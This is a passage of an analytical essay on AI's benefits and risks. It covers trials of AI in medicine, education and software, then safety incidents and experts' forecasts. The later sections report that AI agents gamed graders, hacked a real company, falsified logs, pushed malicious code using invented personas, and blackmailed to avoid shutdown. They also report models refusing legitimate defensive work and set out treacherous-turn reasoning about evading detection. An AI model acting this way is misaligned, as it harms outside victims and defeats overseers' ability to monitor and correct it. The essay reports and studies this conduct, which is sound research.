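In November Amodei still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That month METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. ABC News noted the contrast in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

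None of this made him less hopeful about medicine, and his forecast became, if anything, slightly bolder. In 2024 he counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the *next* five to ten years, although by his June estimate powerful AI might still be a year or two away. He also knows the harm that delay can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His request for a slower pace therefore reflects greater fear of the risks, not a lower estimate of the benefits.

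### Whether institutions set the speed

Kapoor and colleagues cite the claim that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years as an example of "technological determinism". They mean the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle between an invention and its effects. They expect AI to speed up drug discovery, but think people and organisations will determine the pace of progress after that.

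This is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses trials at length. He also says he is less confident about ending poverty than about inventing things, because economic development depends more on human institutions. Kapoor and colleagues think the length of trials can change. They complain that sceptics usually point to trials and stop there, when researchers should also ask how to make testing faster, for example by simulating some of it on computers, and how to reform the agencies that approve drugs. They are starting a research organisation, STABL, partly to study such questions.

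Amodei expects very effective drugs to pass quickly through something like the existing system, as the Covid vaccines did. Kapoor and colleagues expect to wait until people have rebuilt the system, and no amount of intelligence guarantees that they will. If Amodei is right, the time from discovery to ordinary use should fall as soon as AI produces much better treatments. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, it should fall only where laws and working habits have changed, and could vary a great deal between countries with the same AI.

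### Patients in randomised trials

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is among the best tests of AI in medicine. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray. In the other, AI scored each X-ray for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest X-rays and one read the rest. Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, against 262 in the ordinary group, with 44% fewer readings.

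Detecting a cancer does not always save the patient, so the researchers also counted "interval" cancers, the often aggressive ones that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The result appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, and Bhyllabus l'énigme's *AI di Skrining Mamografi* (2026) summarises it for Indonesian readers. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial does show convincingly that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening noticeably worse.

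Screening with AI found 76 extra cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have turned up at that screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have made the woman ill. The researchers have not yet shown whether screening with AI reduces deaths, which would take many more years of follow-up.

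Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, measured deaths in a Taiwanese trial that randomised 39 doctors and nearly 16,000 hospital patients. An AI read recordings of the patients' heartbeats and, in one group, warned the doctor when a patient looked likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other. That is one fewer death for about every 140 patients, from a test that hospitals already do. Few new drugs do as well, but the result only narrowly passed the usual statistical threshold, so it needs repeating.

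AI can also choose who gets a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial of women whose breast X-rays looked normal but whom AI judged to be at high risk. "Early detection failure" was over five times less common among those who also had an MRI scan. Since the comparison included only women the AI had flagged, it shows the value of the scan for them, but not how much better AI is at choosing whom to scan than a doctor with a questionnaire.

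A tool that does well in development may still do poorly in hospitals. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

General chatbots have a shorter record in medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared staff at Kenyan clinics who had an AI checking their work with staff who did not, across almost 40,000 visits. Staff with the AI made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover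 whatever the doctor does, so even a large fall in errors changes few outcomes.

Good results can take a long time to reach other countries. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021. In November 2026 England announced its own trial, EDITH, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Recruitment had begun by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the health service waits for EDITH's results, English women will routinely get AI-assisted screening more than eight years after the first Swedish women in MASAI did. Yet a Stockholm hospital, Capio S:t Göran, replaced one of its two human readers with AI in 2023. The technology was much the same, but the two institutions wanted different amounts of evidence before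 adopting it, a pattern that Kapoor and colleagues predict.

### Drugs designed with AI

AI has so far helped more drugs enter trials than complete them. The clearest published success is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

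A gain of about 120 millilitres over placebo would be excellent if it lasted, because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the two groups' uncertainty ranges overlapped. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug. When the result appeared, the drug had been in human trials for more than three years and still needed a much larger trial.

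Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, got further. In December 2025 the company Takeda reported that it had beaten a placebo in two large final-stage trials. It is debatable whether the drug counts as AI-designed, since its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. Also in 2025, Recursion, a company that uses AI to find new uses for molecules, dropped its treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit on scans faded with longer follow-up.

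*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each stage of trials by the end of 2023. In the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In the second, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with about three in ten of drugs in general. Because only ten molecules had finished the second stage, the true success rate there could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

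If AI-designed drugs did as well as others in the remaining stages, about 18% of those entering trials would reach patients, compared with about 8% of ordinary ones. That would roughly double the number of treatments from the same number of trials, which is a large benefit but far short of Amodei's tenfold increase. The pattern also suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. So far there is little sign that it is much better than people at knowing which biological process to change, the skill his forecast depends on most.

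### Learning with an AI tutor

Three 2026 trials of AI tutors gave very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* describes one of them, in which teachers led classes using the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than pupils there typically gain in a year and enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained the most.

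In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the website alone. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

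The trials differ too much to average their results. Sierra Leone has few trained mathematics teachers, and its pupils used the tutor in supervised lessons. Pupils in Tennessee had other help and could ignore the tutor. The university students could use AI when they were supposed to be practising. A company that sells the tutor ran the most favourable trial, which is a reason to repeat it but not to dismiss it.

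An earlier experiment in a Turkish high school helps explain how a tutor can do harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand pupils an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Those pupils solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but did 17% worse than them in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Other pupils got a version that used teachers' hints and avoided giving away answers. They solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI and did about as well as them in the exam.

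More capable AI would not necessarily fix this, because a chatbot that solves every problem makes it even easier for students to skip the work that produces learning. How teachers and designers use the AI seems to matter more than how capable it is, and on this point education supports Kapoor and colleagues more strongly than medicine does. But education also shows that the benefits need not wait for decades of reform, since eight weeks of well-organised lessons were enough to produce them in Sierra Leone.

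### Code and scientific ideas

AI's effects should appear earliest in software, since few rules apply and programmers adopt new tools quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a large drop in code quality. It is weaker evidence that developers produced more value, because they could meet an output target by splitting one change into two.

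According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, shows how such a gap can arise. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. At the highest figure, a 2.8-fold speedup in coding, releases would increase 1.3-fold if coding were about 36% of the work and people spent the rest on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. With that same share, even infinitely fast coding would increase releases only 1.6-fold. These numbers are only an illustration, since the researchers did not measure s, but they show that a small effect on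 releases is compatible with a very large effect on coding.

The formula does not explain the downloads. People have limited time to try new apps, and developers probably built the most useful ones first. If AI lets someone make an app that was not worth making before, the app's users will often gain little from it.

Scientists report a similar backlog. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. On average they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI appears to give many scientists ideas faster than they can test them, as McCarty's account of laboratory work would suggest.

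The seven-hour figure may be inaccurate, because people are poor judges of the time AI saves them. In 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Even if the scientists are right, time saved on tasks such as writing grant applications leads to more discoveries only if they can spend it on whatever is holding up their research, which they can't do if they are waiting for cells to grow.

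### Productivity and growth

Gains in single tasks should eventually show up in national statistics, but the effect of current AI would be hard to detect there. Economists often estimate this effect by multiplying the share of the economy that AI changes by the cost saving it brings. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) assumes that within ten years AI will affect tasks worth about 4.6% of output and cut their cost by about 14.4%. Productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.7%, over the decade. The estimate is reasonable for 2024-style chatbots that help with some office work. It leaves out new drugs, new products and AI that takes over whole jobs, which are the main reasons people expect large benefits.

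Reports from firms and workers are consistent with small effects so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thousands of executives in four rich countries. About 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% said it had not changed their productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. AI users saved about 3% of their time on average, and the records ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2%.

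Growth figures can overstate or understate AI's benefits. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computers, related equipment and software made up 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Much of that was spending on data centres, which counts as output as they are built, before anyone benefits from the AI inside. But the statistics largely omit the value of free chatbots, which Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated at $97 billion for Americans in 2024, equal to about 0.3% of national output.

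Ordinary swings in productivity growth also hide small effects. American output per hour fell in early 2025 and then grew at an annual rate of about 5% that summer, although AI cannot have changed so much in six months. If productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, statisticians would need about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure of a boost of half a point, while a boost of five points would stand out within a year. The statistics are therefore still weak evidence about whether AI is adding a little to growth, but they rule out the kind of acceleration that would lead towards Christiano's four-year doubling of output.

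Electricity took a long time to raise productivity as well. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. Output per worker rose sharply only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar pattern. But firms can start using a better AI model the day it comes out, without the new buildings and machines that factory owners had to buy. AI may also be able to plan and carry out part of a firm's reorganisation.

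### Trials of tools that keep changing

Almost every trial of AI measures a system that is out of date by the time the results appear. MASAI's researchers recruited their last patient in December 2022, days after the first version of ChatGPT came out, and used older image-reading software. The trial's January 2026 results came nearly five years after it started. METR's time horizon would have doubled about eight times in that period, even at its older, slower pace of once every seven months.

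METR's experiment with programmers shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. In its 2025 result, programmers took 19% more time with AI. In February 2026, METR reported a repeat with newer tools, in which programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI. The range of uncertainty still included no effect, but many participants had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the true saving was probably larger.

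Trials also test AI as an assistant to people who keep their old jobs and routines. This matters because, under Amdahl's law, most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. If AI does 36% of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.5 times as fast. At 90% it goes 5.3 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 9.2 times as fast. One would therefore expect a long run of disappointing trials even if Amodei were right about powerful AI, and Kapoor and colleagues expect the same results if he is wrong.

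Better AI will make fewer mistakes in reading X-rays and perhaps choose better proteins for drugs to target, so the failures of AI-designed drugs up to 2023 are a weak guide to how those designed in 2028 will perform. Other lessons should still hold, because even a better AI cannot make pupils learn from exercises they did not do, or remove the wait to see a drug's long-term effects. Better AI might lead regulators to accept a quicker measure, such as a change in the blood, but researchers would first need evidence that the measure predicts who falls ill.

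These differences affect which benefits people would get if a catastrophe came soon after powerful AI. Better software, tutoring and reading of medical scans could reach hundreds of millions of people within two or three years, because the tools already exist and need little more than permission and training. Cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease would mostly take longer, unless the drugs were so effective that short trials were enough. No trial so far makes the rapid cures in *AI 2027* look likely, though none has tested an AI remotely like the one in that story.

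## What incidents and safe use show about later danger

Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since late 2022, and nothing close to a catastrophe has happened. Many people conclude that AI is basically safe, or at least that its makers know how to keep it safe. How well this record supports that conclusion depends on how closely the past four years resemble the situation people worry about.

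If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a failure, and about three in a million after a million. At that last rate, an AI that did a billion tasks a year would still fail 3,000 times.

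The rule works only if future cases resemble the tested ones. For the risk that an AI would take control of the world given the chance, the relevant trials are occasions when it had that chance. There have been none, and with n = 0 the rule allows any failure rate up to 100%. The trials must also be independent, but copies of one AI share their training, so whatever makes one copy fail may make thousands fail together.

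### The treacherous turn

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to distrust a good safety record in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In what he called a "treacherous turn", a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. A well-meaning AI would also behave well at that stage, so people could not tell the two apart by watching their behaviour. Bostrom imagined years in which smarter systems have fewer accidents and people who predicted disaster lose their credibility.

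The turn need not involve deceit. Bostrom also described an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes clever enough to pursue the same goal by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's incentives can change abruptly while its ability rises smoothly. In his example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but an AI that can hide everything can act, and it might arrive only two hours later.

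Suppose a plan takes 50 hidden steps, and an AI will start only if it has at least a 90% chance of completing them all unnoticed. If people notice each step 5% of the time, that chance is 8%. If they notice each step 1% of the time, it is 61%, and at 0.1% it is 95%. The AI gets steadily better at hiding, but observers see perfect behaviour until it attacks.

That pattern requires a patient AI. Companies replace their models every few months, and an AI that expected its successor to have different aims might act on a 10% chance of success now rather than wait and have none. People would see many such attempts fail. An AI has more reason to wait if it expects its successors to share its aims, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

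A clean record is still evidence against an AI being misaligned and careless. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that an AI is aligned, a 40% chance that it is misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and patient. Suppose also that a careless AI has a one-in-ten chance of getting through a year without a serious incident, while the other two kinds certainly would. After one clean year, the chance that the AI is misaligned falls from 50% to 22%. But the chance that it is misaligned and patient rises from 10% to 16%, and it approaches 17% after many clean years. People would need other evidence to lower that figure, for example from the AI's written reasoning or internal workings.

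### Whether flawed AI gives itself away

The usual reply to Bostrom is that AI would be bad at treachery long before it was good at it. To stay hidden, a misaligned AI would need stable aims, an accurate idea of what people would object to, and enough self-control never to slip in millions of conversations. AI systems would probably acquire these abilities gradually, and companies release new models often, so people should see many AIs that deceive clumsily before they see one that deceives well. Christiano similarly expects the most powerful AI to arrive when "crazy stuff is already happening".

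Yudkowsky doubts that people would recognise the clumsy attempts. An AI that partly understood its situation would avoid some of the things its operators dislike, and he expects the operators to be pleased that it had learned to behave. He accepts that they might instead be alarmed and stop, but he thinks they would then fail to fix the problem and somebody else would go ahead.

Laboratory tests have shown plenty of visible misbehaviour. In 2025, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Their paper *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) adds cases in which models sabotaged code and helped with fraud. This supports the reply to Bostrom, although the researchers designed the scenarios to find such failures.

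Good results in tests are harder to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But AISI found that all the models it tested could, when asked, reliably tell its test scenarios from real use. Such a model might behave well only in tests, so the results are weak evidence about what it would do in real use.

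Short tests can also miss problems that take longer to appear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before its staff began using it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while the company was monitoring this wider use.

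Even a real improvement in behaviour can leave people in more danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes the model as the best behaved so far, but says its failures could be the most dangerous because people will give it more important work and supervise it less. If a new model fails a tenth as often but each failure does a hundred times as much damage, expected harm rises tenfold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

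In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

Some of the exercises were impossible because of a design mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it.

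Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary under the same title that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat. They then spent days trying to make their answers look honest, because they believed the grader would check their methods. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents had the skill to break into a real company, but they were badly mistaken in thinking they needed to.

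The number 700 is a poor measure of how often such agents go wrong. It would imply a very high failure rate if the agents had decided separately to attack, but they shared ideas, gave one another jobs and recruited some to sacrifice their own scores for the group. The attack was closer to one failure that spread among them, and a thousand separate tests of single agents might never have revealed it.

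METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. At least one stayed out because it considered the attack malicious. Early reports underestimated what the agents understood. A late-July heading in Fortune (2026) described an AI that did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, though they worked hard to deceive the grader. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, but every example the investigators saw was a small, easily noticed trial.

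The agents' behaviour mostly supports the view that flawed AI will misbehave early. An AI planning a treacherous turn would be unlikely to attack a well-known company to pass an exam. But people did not notice the misbehaviour early. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening, and Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The agents also began trying to hide evidence once they believed something would check it, which fits Yudkowsky's point about incentives.

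The incident is weaker evidence about the AI that people ordinarily use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a research prototype that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

METR's account also has gaps. OpenAI set the dates and questions the investigators could cover, and it could remove confidential information from their report, although they said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not run the prototype themselves, and they had to use AI to read most of the transcripts. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. That was probably good enough for agents that left such obvious evidence, but it would be a bad way to investigate AI systems that were protecting one another.

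### The British test

AISI had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models never did so in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule for records without failures, their true rate could still be as high as 6.6%. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

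In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had stopped the attempts from succeeding.

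The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. In other runs, though, the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules.

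It is unclear whether Mythos 5 thought its victims were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in a simulation to find out. The model often decided that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

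This is more worrying than ordinary ignorance, because a model that gives good answers about right and wrong, then finds a reason why they don't apply, will do well when questioned about ethics but still act wrongly in practice. Anyone monitoring its reasoning would also find an innocent explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

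Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If training explains it, the incident is a good example of what Christiano hopes for, an early failure that developers noticed and reduced in the next model. But we would also expect to see fewer attacks before a treacherous turn, if the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested.

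Anthropic's search of its own files shows how incomplete such records can be. The company used AI to scan about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and in July reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. It later found that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anyone judging Claude's record that spring would have counted the incidents up to then as safe tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

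### Irving and Kaplan

Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, a non-profit research organisation. He held the same post at AISI after working on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. In his TIME magazine essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (3 October 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He bases this rough figure on how many basic disputes about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

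An interview Irving recorded in June, before the summer's incidents, helps explain his pessimism about evidence. According to Reed, who conducted it, Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes more intelligent than people. At present, people can usually check an AI's work. If they no longer can, methods that rely on checking may stop working, and years of success with weaker AI would not show whether that will happen. The most useful experiments would need superhuman AI, which people are afraid to build.

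Science is also slow to settle disputes. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares it to a court that excludes some good evidence, and cites the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Scientists took about another century to broadly agree that people were warming it, whereas Irving allows at most ten years.

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises Irving's list of the skills an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and coordination between agents. The July incidents included an attempt at each. The agents hacked well and coordinated on a large scale, but their attempts at persuasion failed and their concealment was crude. Irving argues that AI companies are deliberately training their models in very similar skills.

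Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, draws a very different conclusion. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview published five days after Irving's essay, he says it is "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI will come alive, realise that people are exploiting it and wipe them out. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He takes agents more seriously, but wants the public to concentrate on near-term risks such as cybersecurity and legal liability for faulty products.

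On this view, the July incidents look like industrial accidents. OpenAI and AISI ran hazardous tests with faulty exercises and poor monitoring, and the software attacked outsiders. Better containment and the threat of lawsuits would be sensible remedies. Much of the evidence fits this view. The agents showed no sign of hating people or wanting freedom, and many had impossible tasks.

Kaplan's argument works well against the story he describes, but Irving's worry does not require an AI that comes alive or resents anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they were pursuing a passing score. Kaplan is more convincing when he argues that such an attack is far from human extinction. Nothing that happened in July came close to a takeover, and one careful volunteer could stop the worst of AISI's cases. But how quickly AI might become dangerous enough to cause extinction depends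 on its future capabilities, and these incidents provide little evidence about those.

Irving and Kaplan spoke within a week of each other, months after the incidents. Irving put the chance of extinction at 50%, while Kaplan thought it not worth worrying about. Their disagreement supports Irving's claim that evidence will not settle the dispute soon, but it doesn't support his 50% estimate. His argument also creates a problem for the pause he proposes. If experiments on weaker AI reveal little about superhuman AI, a pause will help only if researchers can learn what they need another way, such as from theory. Resolution is pursuing neglected lines of research partly for this reason, but nobody knows whether they will succeed.

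### Whether the incidents worked as warning shots

OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", according to *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A warning is useful only if people respond to it, and the people who ran the tests responded quickly. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, then began tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. OpenAI shut down the prototype, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and let METR's team read over a thousand transcripts. Anthropic described its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

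These measures make similar accidents less likely, but most deal with containing the agents rather than with why they behaved as they did. METR has asked companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones. Stronger safeguards can also hinder defence. Fortune reported in July that Hugging Face had tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The company switched to a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

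The incidents also changed what AI companies said about speed. Amodei cited the break-in when he called for a slowdown in September, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) describes growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to act on it. By mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had released more capable models, and METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before. Nothing in the public record shows a slowdown, though the companies might have gone even faster without the incidents.

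Governments did less. The Record reported in August that the incidents had rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability and disclosure. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A week earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

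This resembles what Yudkowsky predicted in 2021, based on the example of Covid. The disease plainly frightened governments, he argued, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. He expected AI to cause similar alarm but lead to few of the measures that someone who took the danger seriously would want. However, four months is a short time to pass laws, and the July incidents hurt nobody. An incident that hurt people might produce a much stronger response.

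Developers' response to these attacks could make later warnings rarer without making AI safer. If they train models until such attacks stop, the models may learn to respect other people's property, or they may get better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that nothing in the simulation is real.

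## Forecasts and surveys of experts and the public

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates when AGI will arrive and how many years will pass between AGI and four later events. Forecasters usually give only one date for AGI and one probability of disaster, which doesn't show how long people could enjoy the benefits before a disaster. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates a 25% chance that it will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

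| Time from AGI until | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

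Alexander expects AI to overtake the best humans quickly because chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. He expects adoption to be slower because personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were invaluable. AI has spread faster than computers did, and a capable enough AI could install itself and train the staff, so he guesses adoption will take 10 years. If his medians are about right, AI smarter than any human will probably exist before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading.

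The table gives the same median for widespread automation and the point of no return, so it doesn't show which comes first. If the two were independent and equally likely to be early or late, the point of no return would come first half the time. Alexander thinks they are connected. By his definition, AI has passed the point of no return only if it could also survive without people, which means running its own power stations and data centres. An AI would probably need to be in wide use to do that, unless it was persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it.

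In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. AI capable of a century of progress in a year appears at around the same time. Economic output then rises sharply, and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. People would have several years of widespread automation before or close to the point of no return. A drug that AI designed in 2031 would reach patients in about 2039 if trials still took eight years, so the first wave of new medicines might just arrive in time, though most of the century of progress would come too late.

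Alexander's figures also imply a one-in-four chance that fewer than three years separate AGI from the point of no return. In that case, people would get little beyond better software. Alexander calls his estimate of that gap "hand-wavey", and he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, so his agreement with its models is not independent support for them.

### Alexander's estimates of risk

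Given the safety work companies actually do, Alexander thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He thinks the chance would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. If the first AIs do not want to eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered disease along the way. Together, these estimates give a 44% chance of one outcome or the other (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%).

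Alexander does not give that total, and his figure for "doom" is 20%. The higher figure is closer to the usual meaning of existential risk, but it includes futures in which most people survive. He also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will seem like utopia to the people living in it, and thinks it would seem like utopia to us too in about half of those cases.

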